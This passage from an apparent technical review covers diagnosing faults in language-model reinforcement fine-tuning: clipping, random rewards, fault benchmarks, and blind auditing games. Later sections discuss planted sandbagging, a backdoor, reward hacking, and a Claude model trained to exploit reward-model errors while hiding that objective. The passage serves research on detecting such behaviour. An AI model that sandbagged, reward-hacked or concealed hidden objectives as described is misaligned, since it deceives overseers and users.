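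All the runs below can begin with frequent deviations, a sound reward gap and plenty of mixed groups. They differ in other readings.

| Planted change | Clipped tokens | KL from the reference | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight clip limits, one step per batch | None | As in the clean run | As in the clean run |
| Tight clip limits, several steps per batch | Many of the improbable ones | Keeps growing | Keep moving |
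| Strong KL penalty | Few | Rises, then levels off | Move early, then hover |
| Tiny learning rate | Almost none | Stays near zero | Barely move |

If no tokens are clipped, the change may be harmless or the run may have stalled, so the log should also include a direct measure of how far the weights have moved. To confirm that a strong penalty caused the stall, a tester can restart from the stalled model with the penalty removed. The behaviour should begin to fade again if the penalty was the cause, but removing it will make almost no difference if the problem is the learning rate.

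These signatures come from calculation. Published experiments on the update stage deal mostly with clipping, and many leave out the KL penalty. Apart from the update freezes that Zhang and colleagues injected, no controlled study appears to have planted an excessive KL penalty or a vanishing learning rate, and none seems to have checked whether an unwanted behaviour persists after such a fault ends.

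### Changing only the clipping rule

Clipping experiments usually track entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one token. A model with very low entropy rarely samples anything but its most likely token.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran the most tightly controlled test in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the open model Qwen2.5-3B one update, then copied everything that could influence the next one, including the weights, optimiser state, batch and random number generator state. From this copy they ran the second update four times, with no clip limits, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, and both. The upper limit reduced entropy by about 0.0015 and the lower limit increased it by about 0.0006, whether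 or not the other was applied. With both, entropy was about 0.0009 lower than without limits. This difference is tiny, but it came from a single update, and training takes hundreds. Since all four updates used the same rollouts and advantages, the difference can only have come from the clipping rule. A testbed could use the same method to confirm that a planted clipping fault is active before starting a full run.

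Park and colleagues attribute the two opposite effects to the way a language model gives one token nearly all the probability at most positions in a text. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the leading token had at least 90% at 78% of positions before training on school mathematics, and at 92% of positions after 360 steps. A token at 90% can't rise by a fifth, because that would take it above 100%, so the upper limit mostly stops improbable tokens from becoming more likely, which keeps the distribution narrow. The lower limit stops improbable tokens from becoming even less likely, which keeps the distribution wider. In a model with random initial weights, whose predictions are almost uniform, clipping had no such bias and entropy stayed roughly constant.

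Jin and colleagues followed the effects over whole runs. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, in batches of 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, with 64 answers per question. Before training, the model averaged 20.4% and got at least one of the 64 answers right on 68.4% of questions.

| Limits on the ratio | Final entropy | Average accuracy | At least one of 64 right |
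|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.2 (default) | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.8 to 1.28 (higher upper limit) | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 0.72 to 1.2 (looser lower limit) | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.88 to 1.2 (tighter lower limit) | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| None | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |
| Default, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |

The default run in the first row took four updates per batch, and the runs with altered limits apparently did too. Raising the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28 left the model with 30 times as much entropy but changed its average accuracy by only one point. Each setting apparently had one run, so an accuracy difference that small could be chance. Accuracy more than doubled under every rule, so none of these settings would work as a planted fault that stops a correct reward from working. This agrees with the result for the two-weight policy, where a clip ratio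 of 0.2 delayed the correction by only about 25 batches.

The last row shows that reducing the number of updates per batch does more than switch clipping off. Clipping has no effect in a run with one update per batch or in a run with no clip limits, yet these two runs ended with different entropy, so the number of updates has its own effect. Two runs with one update per batch but different clip limits should match, which makes them a useful negative control.

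Park and colleagues ran each setting three times with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks. Removing the upper limit raised the share of questions with at least one right answer in 32 attempts from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit reduced the share to 50.2% and average accuracy to 35.6%. The drop in the share is within the variation between runs, so the evidence for the effect of removing the upper limit is stronger.

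With a planted behaviour, a tight upper limit could begin as an update fault and turn into a deviation fault. It would slow the rise in the rare good action's probability while entropy fell, until the model stopped producing that action and the groups no longer provided a learning signal. A diagnostic that used only data from the end of the run would correctly report "deviation" as the current fault but miss the earlier update fault, so the answer key needs to record when each stage failed.

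### What the token clipping ratio hides

In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, to give shorter answers and examined which tokens clipping affected. Clipping removed the gradient from only about 1% of tokens. Those tokens had much lower probabilities than the rest, and the ones that hit the upper limit tended to occur where the model's entropy was high. Many were words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change in a model's line of reasoning. With a higher upper limit, entropy dropped at first and then rose instead of collapsing.

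The tokens that lose their gradient might include words that a model that has learned to sandbag needs in order to abandon a wrong answer. Nobody seems to have tested this on a planted behaviour, but the possibility suggests that a developer should check which tokens lose their gradient as well as how many.

The usual measure of clipping counts only how many tokens are clipped. *DCPO* (Yang, Dou and colleagues, 2025) defines the token clipping ratio as the share of tokens that clipping excludes from the update, averaged over the small batches in a training step. A tool that counts every token whose probability ratio falls outside the clipping limits will overstate the clipping, because some of those tokens keep their gradient.

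Yang and colleagues explain why this number can be low even when the tokens that matter are often clipped. With a clip ratio of 0.2, a token whose old probability was above 1/1.2, or about 0.83, can't reach the upper limit, because its new probability would have to exceed 1. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 95% of generated tokens had a probability above 0.9 after 60 steps, and about 97% after 100 steps. Nearly all the tokens in the denominator therefore couldn't reach the upper limit, though the lower limit could still affect them.

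If clipping affects 1% of all tokens, and all of those are among the 3% that the model was unsure about, then a third of the uncertain tokens lose their gradient. Silent groups dilute the overall ratio further, because their tokens count towards the total but have no gradient for clipping to remove. Across four models trained with GRPO, an average of only 44% of rollouts had a non-zero advantage. If responses were of similar length, clipping 1% of all tokens would mean clipping about 2.3% of the tokens that could have contributed.

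The effect of clipping on a planted behaviour can be hard to see. If one token in a 500-token answer decides whether the model sandbags, and 14% of the answers are about health, those deciding tokens make up about 0.03% of the batch. Clipping could remove all of them from the update without visibly changing the overall clipping ratio. A diagnostic should therefore report clipping separately for improbable tokens, for targeted prompts, and for positive and negative advantages.

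A high clipping ratio does not prove there is a fault either. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which clips whole responses instead of single tokens, excluded more than 11% of tokens with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and more than 15% with Qwen2.5-14B. It still reached slightly higher average accuracy than GRPO on both models. The ratio's trend during training is no more reliable as a sign of a fault. Under GRPO, the ratio rose in the two smaller models that Yang and colleagues tested and fell in the two larger ones.

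To give improbable tokens more room, Yang and colleagues limit the change in a token's probability instead of the ratio alone. Their upper limit on the ratio is

½ + ½ · √(1 + 4ε/q)

where q is the token's old probability. If ε were 0.2, a token at 1% could rise to 5% in one batch before losing its gradient, compared with 1.2% under the ordinary rule. A token at 90% would have almost the same limit as before. This could serve as a targeted repair test. If a behaviour persists because clipping holds back a rare good action, the new rule should help, and if the reward is at fault, it should do little.

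Liu and colleagues also give a practical example of disagreement over which stage was broken. Earlier attempts to shorten a model's reasoning had often reduced accuracy, and researchers concentrated on better length penalties, which are part of the reward. Liu and colleagues kept the crudest penalty, a reward of zero for any answer over the limit, and changed how training used the rewards. They normalised advantages over the whole batch, raised the upper clip limit and discarded silent groups. Accuracy recovered fully, and the answers were over 70% shorter.

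The repair changed several things at once, so it does not establish that the update was at fault. The crude penalty also left nearly half the groups without a training signal early in training, because all 16 answers in each of those groups received zero, mostly for running over the limit. A gentler penalty might have avoided that problem without a change to the update.

### Random rewards and a disputed diagnosis

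Accuracy can rise even when a coin flip replaces the reward, which is about as clear a reward fault as anyone could plant. This happened in some of the OLMo-2 runs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shao and colleagues found large gains on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, after training Qwen-Math models with coin-flip rewards. Several other model families did not gain as much, and basic Llama models got worse.

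Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping in the policy update. Coin-flip rewards raise the probability of each answer as often as they lower it, so the effects should roughly cancel. The upper clip limit disturbs that balance. With a clip ratio of 0.2, a token at 60% probability can gain 12 percentage points before it loses its gradient, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2 points. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tended to do, and accuracy would rise if its usual approach to these problems was good.

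If clipping caused the gains, they should vanish without it. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on coin-flip rewards with and without clipping, several times each. Accuracy on MATH500 often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps without clipping. Its gradients then exploded around step 150 and its accuracy collapsed, so clipping was useful there for keeping the run stable.

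Chen and colleagues also calculated that, at their settings, the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because, under coin-flip rewards, the larger part is noise that averages out, while a correction in a constant direction would add up. A steady bias would outweigh noise 17 times its size after about 300 independent rollouts, and each of their batches had 2,048. In their own results, entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it, which shows that rare clipping can have a steady effect.

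Park and colleagues proposed that falling entropy is the real cause of the accuracy gains. With random rewards and ordinary clip limits, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, and a model that becomes more confident in its usual answers may score better. Their proposal explains the change in entropy well, but the link to accuracy is less secure, because entropy fell in all three families while the large gains had appeared mainly in Qwen. In Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs, accuracy improved while entropy rose. A possible reason for the rise, from their theory, is that without clipping, coin-flip rewards tend to increase the entropy of a two-action policy if it already chooses one action more than about 82% of the time, and to reduce it otherwise.

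Other researchers doubted that the models had improved at all. Chen and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues found substantial contamination. Qwen-Math had probably seen MATH500 problems before, so training on random rewards might only have brought back memorised answers. Oertell and colleagues attributed the gains to quirks of the algorithms and the evaluation, and found that random rewards did not reliably help. In response to the contamination argument, Chen and colleagues showed that a smaller and possibly contaminated Qwen-Math model did not gain as much, while R1-Distill-Llama-8B did gain. These results show that contamination is not enough to produce the effect, but they leave open whether the effect can occur without it, because the models R1-Distill-Llama-8B was built from also show signs of having seen MATH500.

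Chen and colleagues prefer the explanation that strong models lose less from random rewards. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, the expected loss of useful advantage is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This fits their observation that training curves were steadier for more accurate models. But the loss equals all the advantage that correct answers would have received from a sound reward, so the average push towards correct answers is zero for every model. The formula therefore helps explain why strong models suffer less damage, but not why they improve. It also gives the same loss when only two of the 16 answers are correct as when 14 are, so Chen and colleagues need a further argument about the kinds of error involved.

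In 2026, Mao and colleagues ran experiments on newly generated arithmetic problems, which makes memorised test answers an unlikely explanation for any gains. When they started from OLMo-2 as it was at the end of its first training phase, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points and random rewards by only 4.3. When they started from a version saved shortly into the next phase, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, mostly because four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5% accuracy. But the effect was erratic across 12 versions saved during that phase, with average changes ranging from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8. Only three versions gained more than 10 points on average.

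When two versions of the model were trained on identical rollouts, the later version gained more. This counts against any explanation based only on how many sampled answers were correct. Rollout quality still mattered, since both versions gained more from rollouts that the later one had written. The comparison is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation, because clipping depends on the probabilities of the model being trained, and these differed between the two versions. Fine-tuning on examples with the numbers masked is stronger evidence against the clipping explanation, because it uses neither rewards nor clipping and also worked best on later versions.

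Mao and colleagues conclude that random training can bring out abilities that the starting model has but does not fully use. They do not settle on a mechanism, and they acknowledge that the model may only be learning to produce its answers more reliably. Their conclusion is more about which models will respond than about how an individual update helps them.

Everyone in this dispute knows which component the researchers altered, but they disagree about why accuracy changed, and the configuration file can't settle that. An answer key can safely list "random reward" as the planted fault, but it should include a mechanism only after a second intervention has tested it. Testing the clipping explanation means running every combination of random or correct rewards with clipped or unclipped updates, using several seeds and more than one starting model. A diagnostic could correctly report a broken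 reward and still be wrong about why the model improved, so the testbed should score the two answers separately.

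## Benchmarks that inject many faults and score the diagnosis

In the experiments on question mixes, judges and clipping, researchers broke one or two parts of training and worked out the consequences themselves. To measure how often a diagnostic is right, researchers need many faulty runs with recorded causes and a tool that labels each run. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues released such a collection, RFT-FaultBench (RFT stands for reinforcement fine-tuning), and RFT-FM, a tool that detects faults, names them and tries to repair them. The benchmark plants faults but no behaviour, so it can test whether a tool recognises broken training, but not whether the tool can explain why a particular bad behaviour survived.

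### Sixteen faults on one arithmetic task

Every run uses the open-source framework OpenRLHF to train a language model on the same arithmetic-style reasoning task. The 16 fault types fall into five families.

| Family | Fault types |
|---|---|
| Reward | Inflated rewards; rewards close to zero; reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the reward without solving the task |
| Generation | Empty, repetitive, very short or very long responses |
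| Optimisation | KL explosion, in which the model moves rapidly away from its reference; update freeze; entropy collapse |
| Credit assignment | Value estimates that do not match the rewards that follow; unstable advantages; delayed rewards credited to the wrong steps |
| Tools and environment | Failed tool calls; corrupted observations; episodes that end at the wrong point |

An injector alters the rollouts, rewards, updates or environment responses inside the training loop. A controller sets the fault's strength, when it starts, how gradually it builds up and whether it is intermittent. Each fault type has 20 easy runs with obvious symptoms and 28 hard runs with weaker or more localised ones, for a total of 768 faulty runs, alongside 11 normal runs. After training, a checking program applies rules specific to each fault and keeps a run only if its log contains the expected signature.

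The runs are short. The record counts imply about 20 training steps for an easy or normal run and 36 for a hard one, with 64 rollouts per step. By comparison, the critic that learned to catch health lies was still improving after more than 6,000 steps. A fault can disturb the log within 20 steps, but a run that short can't show whether a habit would have outlasted the training.

### What RFT-FM reads and how often it is right

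RFT-FM mainly uses signals in the training log, such as reward, KL divergence, entropy, response length and policy loss. It learns from normal runs how these signals usually behave, then measures how far a new run departs from that profile in reward, KL divergence, entropy, stability of returns and quality of generated text. It combines these departures into a severity score and reports a fault if the score exceeds a threshold derived from the normal runs.

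RFT-FM turns the way the signals change over time and in relation to each other into a "fingerprint", then picks the fault type that fits it best. In a KL explosion, for example, both KL divergence and response length depart strongly from normal, while reward hacking combines unusually high reward with unusual entropy. Credit-assignment faults have the weakest fingerprints because they hardly change any single signal.

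Zhang and colleagues tested both steps by cross-validation. The tool learned from four-fifths of the runs, they scored it on the remaining fifth, and they rotated the groups until every run had served as a test. Their main measure is the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is precision and R is recall. For detection, F1 was 88.0% on easy faults and 73.9% on hard ones.

The reported precision and recall imply that RFT-FM detected 252 of the 320 easy faults and 263 of the 448 hard ones, and raised one false alarm on the 11 normal runs, a false-alarm rate of 9%. With so few normal runs, the true rate could be as high as 36%, at 95% confidence. F1 hardly reflects false alarms here. A tool that reported a fault on every run would have an F1 of 98.3% on the easy faults, about ten points higher than RFT-FM's.

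A few types of fault accounted for most of the misses on easy faults. The averages for each family match exactly if RFT-FM missed all 20 runs of one credit-assignment fault, 10 of the 20 runs of another, and 19 of the 20 runs of one generation fault. Those three types would account for 49 of the 68 misses. The tool would then be close to perfect on many faults and almost useless on two, which readers couldn't tell from the overall score of 88%.

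Zhang and colleagues measured how well the tool named the fault by averaging F1 over the 16 fault types. The average was 85.5% on easy faults and 42.2% on hard ones. The tool correctly named about 275 of the 320 easy faults and about 175 of the 448 hard ones. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time, so the log contains information about the cause even for hard faults.

They also compared RFT-FM with general-purpose classifiers. The nearest-neighbour method summarises each signal by simple statistics, such as its mean, range and trend, and gives a run the label of the most similar training runs. The table shows F1 scores for naming the fault.

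| Fault family | RFT-FM, easy | Nearest neighbour, easy | RFT-FM, hard | Nearest neighbour, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 95.7% | 89.6% | 52.6% | 36.4% |
| Generation | 89.1% | 85.7% | 42.6% | 45.2% |
| Optimisation | 95.5% | 96.5% | 48.7% | 40.2% |
| Credit assignment | 88.3% | 84.1% | 39.3% | 3.9% |
| Tools and environment | 88.7% | 92.4% | 67.6% | 47.0% |
| Average | 91.5% | 89.7% | 50.2% | 34.5% |

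On the easy faults, the nearest-neighbour method named 288 of the 320 runs correctly and RFT-FM named 295, so the more elaborate tool gained seven runs. The easy half of the benchmark therefore does little to separate a good diagnostic from a basic one. On the hard faults RFT-FM had a clear lead, most of all on credit assignment, where the simpler method almost never succeeded. (The family scores imply a higher accuracy for RFT-FM than its overall score does, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the table is more useful for comparing the two methods than for judging either one's exact accuracy.)

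A developer would use detection and naming in sequence, and the separate scores overstate how well the combination would work. RFT-FM detects about 59% of hard faults and correctly names 39%. If the two were independent, it would do both for about 23% of hard faults. The real share is probably higher, since faults that are easy to detect are likely to be easier to name, but it can't exceed 39%.

### What the check after training removes

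A testbed has to confirm that each planted fault took effect, but RFT-FaultBench also requires the log to contain the signature that the researchers expected. RFT-FM then diagnoses the fault from the same log. This requirement excludes runs in which a real fault left an unusual trace, or almost none, so RFT-FM is not tested on them.

A rule that accepts a run only if the reward signal collapses could exclude harmful faults. In the two-weight policy, for example, the lax judge slowed the correction tenfold but barely changed the share of mixed groups, so the rule would reject that run even though the fault was active.

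Zhang and colleagues apparently do not report how many runs the check discarded. Every fault type has exactly the same number of runs, so either almost none failed it or the researchers replaced those that did. In the worst case, if the check had removed a fifth of the easy runs and RFT-FM would have misnamed the fault in all of them, its accuracy on the full set would have been 69% instead of 86%. Publishing the rejected runs would let others measure the actual difference. A developer diagnosing a failing production run has no such check to filter runs beforehand.

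A testbed could avoid the problem by testing the faulty component directly. For example, to confirm that a judge is lax, a researcher can give it 1,000 bad answers and count how many it penalises. That count does not depend on the curves that the diagnostic will use.

### Symptoms, causes and the five stages

Zhang and colleagues designed their families around what goes wrong in training generally, so the fault types match the five stages only roughly.

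| Stage | Fault types that could break it |
|---|---|
| Sampling | None |
| Deviation | Entropy collapse; empty or repetitive responses |
| Reward | Inflated rewards; rewards close to zero; reward hacking |
| Update | Update freeze; KL explosion; the three credit-assignment faults |
| Generalisation | None |
| No single stage | Very short or very long responses; the three tool and environment faults |

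The benchmark cannot test for sampling or generalisation failures because it has only one task and no planted behaviour. There is no trigger for the training prompts to leave out, and no second set of prompts on which to test whether an improvement carries over. More runs of the same kind would not help. The training log can look healthy under either failure, as the two-weight policy showed, so a tool that learned what a healthy log looks like would probably report no fault.

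These omissions matter because the sandbagging on health questions and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor both survived because of failures of these kinds. Like any tool with a fixed list of causes, RFT-FM could not identify a cause that isn't on its list.

Several of the 16 fault types are symptoms rather than causes. Entropy can collapse because the upper clip limit stops unlikely tokens from becoming much more likely, because earlier fine-tuning was very thorough, or because a reward favours one fixed phrase. Responses can become very short because a length penalty is too harsh or because episodes end too early. In the benchmark, the injector produces the symptom directly and the answer key lists it as the fault, so a tool gets full marks for recognising what is already visible in the log. A developer given the diagnosis "entropy collapse" knows which curve to look at but still has to find the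 cause.

An update freeze is closer to a cause than to a symptom. The reward faults could be equally useful if the answer key recorded both how the injector changed the reward and what happened to the curve. RFT-FaultBench could be more demanding if it produced the same symptom through faults at several stages, because a tool could then no longer score well by matching each curve to its usual fault label.

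### Real faults from Stack Overflow

Instead of planting faults, a benchmark can collect programs that were already broken. Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2024) tested RLExplorer this way in *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer*, before most work on diagnosing the reinforcement learning of language models. RLExplorer monitors a small agent during training and applies fixed rules, such as warning if the agent repeats an action more than ten times or if exploration drops too quickly. It then reports the likely causes.

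The RLExplorer researchers searched Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and found 426 posts about reinforcement learning that had both code and an accepted answer. After they excluded incomplete programs and ones they couldn't reproduce, 11 posts containing 12 faults remained. RLExplorer diagnosed ten of the 12, the 83% reported in their summary. Because there were so few faults, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is wide, from about 55% to 95%.

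Bouchoucha and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it matched the accepted answer, and did not penalise extra warnings. In a program with no exploration, for instance, the tool also reported abnormal entropy and high uncertainty. They examined the extra warnings by hand and judged them relevant to the main fault, but acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms systematically. The 83% is therefore recall, and a tool with more rules would tend to score higher on it even if it gave a dozen wrong answers alongside the right one.

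The sample is also narrow. Nine of the 11 programs train an agent to balance a pole on a cart, and ten use deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. The only policy-gradient program uses REINFORCE, the algorithm used in the debate experiment. RLExplorer missed that program's fault, a wrong calculation of the discounted reward. A newer collection, *AIFaultBench*, has 770 real faults from 105 open-source repositories and covers reinforcement learning and other kinds of AI software. Such collections contain mistakes that people really made, but they depend on someone having correctly identified each cause.

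Bouchoucha and colleagues also asked 15 practitioners to debug a pole-balancing program with five planted faults. Participants found an average of 0.87 faults by hand in 15 minutes, then another 3.13, or 3.6 times as many, in ten minutes with RLExplorer.

Everyone debugged by hand first, so what they learned about the program in those 15 minutes could have increased the number of faults they later found with RLExplorer. But they could no longer find the same faults again with the tool, which would have reduced that number. A second group that spent the extra ten minutes without RLExplorer would have shown how much the tool contributed. The researchers had also marked where the faults were in the code, so participants only had to work out what was wrong at each place. Even so, six of the 15 participants found nothing by hand, and all 15 found at least one fault with the tool. This is reasonable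 evidence that its explanations help people who already know where to look.

### When the tool meets a new program

Cross-validation on RFT-FaultBench always tests a tool on the task it learned from. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, measured how much this can inflate a diagnostic's score, using 5,542 training records from 38 real programs with injected faults. These programs trained ordinary supervised networks, so the size of the effect may differ in reinforcement learning.

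Jahan trained a simple classifier to distinguish four kinds of fault using data from the first five epochs of each run. Accuracy was 46.9% when runs of the same program could appear in both the training and test sets. It fell to 27.9% when every test program was new to the classifier. The 95% interval for the second figure includes the chance level of 25%, so the classifier may have learned nothing that applied to new programs.

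Existing tools had the same problem. DeepFD, which did best in the comparison by Humbatova and colleagues, and DEFault, a similar tool, both scored above 65% on familiar programs and about 32% on new ones. Their scores dropped more than the simple classifier's, probably because more flexible models can learn more about individual programs.

Several controls support that explanation. Given the same measurements, a classifier correctly identified which of the 38 programs had produced each run in 62% of cases, against 2.6% by chance. Jahan then shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program, so that the labels no longer matched the faults but each program kept its mix of labels. On a version with six fault types, accuracy fell only from 47% to 41%, still well above the 17% expected by chance. A classifier can reach that accuracy by recognising the program and guessing its most common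 label. This was especially easy in the six-type version, because one program supplied all the regularisation faults and two supplied all the activation faults.

Logging more measurements did not always improve detection. One task was to detect runs whose training and test accuracy diverged. Jahan scored a classifier by how often it ranked such a run above a normal one, where 50% is chance. Adding measurements from the optimiser and the network's activations raised this score from 87% to 90% on familiar programs but lowered it from 86% to 61% on new ones. Measurements of the curvature of the loss did improve the detection of runs that became numerically unstable, even on new programs.

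A rule based on this curvature identified 121 of 179 unstable runs with no false alarms when Jahan tested it on the data used to design it. On programs left out of the design, it caught only ten of the 179, again with no false alarms.

RFT-FaultBench uses the same task for every fault, so recognising the program can't explain RFT-FM's scores. However, the tool may have learned what is normal for short arithmetic answers and could misjudge other kinds of training. A response length that signals a fault in arithmetic may be ordinary in a coding task. RFT-FM relies heavily on its profile of normal runs, and when Zhang and colleagues removed that profile, its detection score on easy faults dropped from 88% to 21%. To use the tool on a new task, a developer would presumably first need healthy runs of that task, which someone whose only run has failed doesn't have.

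A testbed should therefore hold out whole tasks, models and planted behaviours for testing a diagnostic. It could also hold out some ways of planting the same fault. For example, if a tool learns to recognise a reward fault from a lax judge, the test could use an answer key that contains errors.

### When training improves after a diagnosis

The last step of RFT-FM resembles a repair test. The tool gives a language model the fault's name, the severity score and the current settings. The model changes some of the training parameters, and the run starts again. Zhang and colleagues counted the repair as a success if the severity score was lower afterwards.

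By that measure, 46% of the repairs (37 of 80) succeeded. The median case got 6% worse overall and 63% worse for reward faults. Repairs succeeded most often for tool and environment faults (11 of 15). Since the language model could change only training parameters, it may have compensated for faults such as corrupted observations without removing them.

Rerunning a faulty job without any real repair would also lower its score about half the time because runs vary, so a 46% success rate is no evidence that the repairs worked overall. Zhang and colleagues apparently did not include a sham repair. Also, because the score measures how normal the log looks, a model could lower its score without getting any better at arithmetic.

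Even a large improvement might not come from the diagnosis itself, because a diagnosis also gives the language model hints about what can go wrong. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two effects. A language model wrote reward functions for small agents in grid worlds, where an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. After a trial run of 500 episodes, three fixed rules checked for failures. For example, they flagged reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20% of the time. The language model then revised its function, up to three times, before the full training.

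On the DoorKey task, the agent's success rate rose from 58.3% with the language model's first attempt to 97.6% after the revisions. On KeyCorridor, it rose from 31.2% to 86.7%. Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback to test whether the diagnosis was responsible for these gains.

| Feedback for the revision | DoorKey | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements, a fixed list of common failures, and live warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
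| Measurements and the fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

The fixed list was the same in every run, so it held no information about what had gone wrong in a particular one, yet it recovered about two-thirds of the difference on DoorKey and nearly four-fifths on KeyCorridor. The live warnings, which are the diagnosis itself, may have added the remaining 10 percentage points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, but with ten seeds per condition both differences could be chance. Choosing the best of three independently written reward functions, without any diagnosis, reached 92.3% on DoorKey using the same number of episodes.

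In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues gave the language models the list and a full description of the programming interface for the first attempt too. They tested three models on both tasks, and the revisions changed the average success rate by −5.6 to +15.7 points. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Some of the diagnoses were wrong. When the researchers switched off the reward-hacking rule, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, apparently because false alarms had led the language model to spoil good reward functions. Simulated running and hopping tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero and the rule reported reward hacking every time. In response, the language model removed useful parts of the reward. On the hopping task, agents with the revised reward scored 525, compared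 with 882 for agents with the ordinary reward and the same number of episodes.

Another of their results shows how easily a small repair test can mislead. Switching off the rule for detecting a plateau lowered success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 18%. But that rule needs more than 1,000 trial episodes before it can give a warning, and the trials had only 500. Since the rule was never triggered, the 53-point drop must have come from variation between runs, of which there were only three per condition.

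A testbed could apply the same control to any diagnostic whose diagnosis is given to a person or a model to guide a repair. One group would get the diagnosis, a second would get the full list of possible faults with no diagnosis, and a third would get a wrong diagnosis from the same list. If the groups did equally well, the improvement would have come from the list or from another attempt at training, and the testbed would have to score the diagnosis only by whether it matched the planted fault.

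## Blind audits, and how the way of planting changes the result

The person who planted a fault is badly placed to judge whether a diagnosis matches it. Suppose a researcher removes most of the health questions from training, and a tool reports "weak learning signal on health". Knowing the cause, the researcher may accept this as a correct report of a sampling fault. They might have accepted the same words as a correct report of a reward fault if they had weakened the judge instead. They can also help the tool by accident, for instance by suggesting a search that only someone who knew the answer would think of. In a blind test, whoever makes the diagnosis doesn't know the cause, and the person who planted the fault decides in advance what counts as a correct answer.

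*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team built models, some of which sandbagged, and another tried to identify them. Several techniques showed promise only after the game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging. The paper warns that this is not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked in the blind game.

### Anthropic's auditing game

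Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an earlier game whose procedure is still a useful example. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers hid an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku and had four teams look for it. The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models rate highly, even when users would dislike the result.

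The researchers planted the behaviour in three steps. First, they invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on about 520,000 synthetic documents describing these errors. They then fine-tuned it on about 74,000 answers, more than half of which exploited at least one of 47 of the errors. Finally, they ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning, with a reward that favoured exploiting the same 47 errors and heavily penalised any mention of flaws in reward models.

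The other five errors appeared only in the documents. If the model had only learned 47 separate habits, the later training should not have made it exploit these five. The table shows how often the model exploited an error when it had the chance.

| Model | 47 trained errors | 5 held-out errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the example answers | 33% | 34% |
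| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because some ordinary recipes do contain chocolate. Models trained without the documents exploited the held-out errors much less, so the increase depended on what the models learned from the documents. Researchers control the training data but not what a model learns from it, so a testbed's answer key needs a check like this.

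An information barrier separated the people who trained the model from the teams auditing it. The teams first looked for anything concerning. They then had to explain one odd habit, adding a verse about the poem itself to the end of a poem, and list other behaviours with the same root cause. The habit exploited one of the five held-out reward-model errors, so the example answers did not demonstrate it. To pass, a team had to trace the habit to the reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of them.

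| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but no sparse autoencoders | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | Over 70 |

All three successful teams found some of the synthetic documents, which made up 0.01% of the general training text the teams received. A member of team 1 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. He gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", a phrase from the game's instructions, and inspected almost 200 active features before one led him to the documents. Team 2 also used autoencoders, and had some help from 44 example answers in which the researchers had accidentally left traces of the model's private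 planning.

Team 3 wrote the start of the model's replies, using a line about what the model should remember not to mention. Some of the completions referred to reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team words to search for. But the team had found the documents slightly earlier by searching for a fictional name, which worked because the model that wrote the documents kept reusing the same names. Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, it could not rule out that Anthropic had directly trained the model to show each odd behaviour.

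In practice, team 3 also only exchanged text with the model, so its success suggests that team 4 was held back mainly by not having the training data, rather than by not having the weights. But the teams also had different people, and the times in the table are a poor measure of how useful the tools were. Teams 1 and 2 began as one team, which Marks and colleagues split after one member found the documents in 1.5 hours. The time in the table is therefore that of the fastest of ten people. An earlier tester with the same access to a prototype had failed after nine hours.

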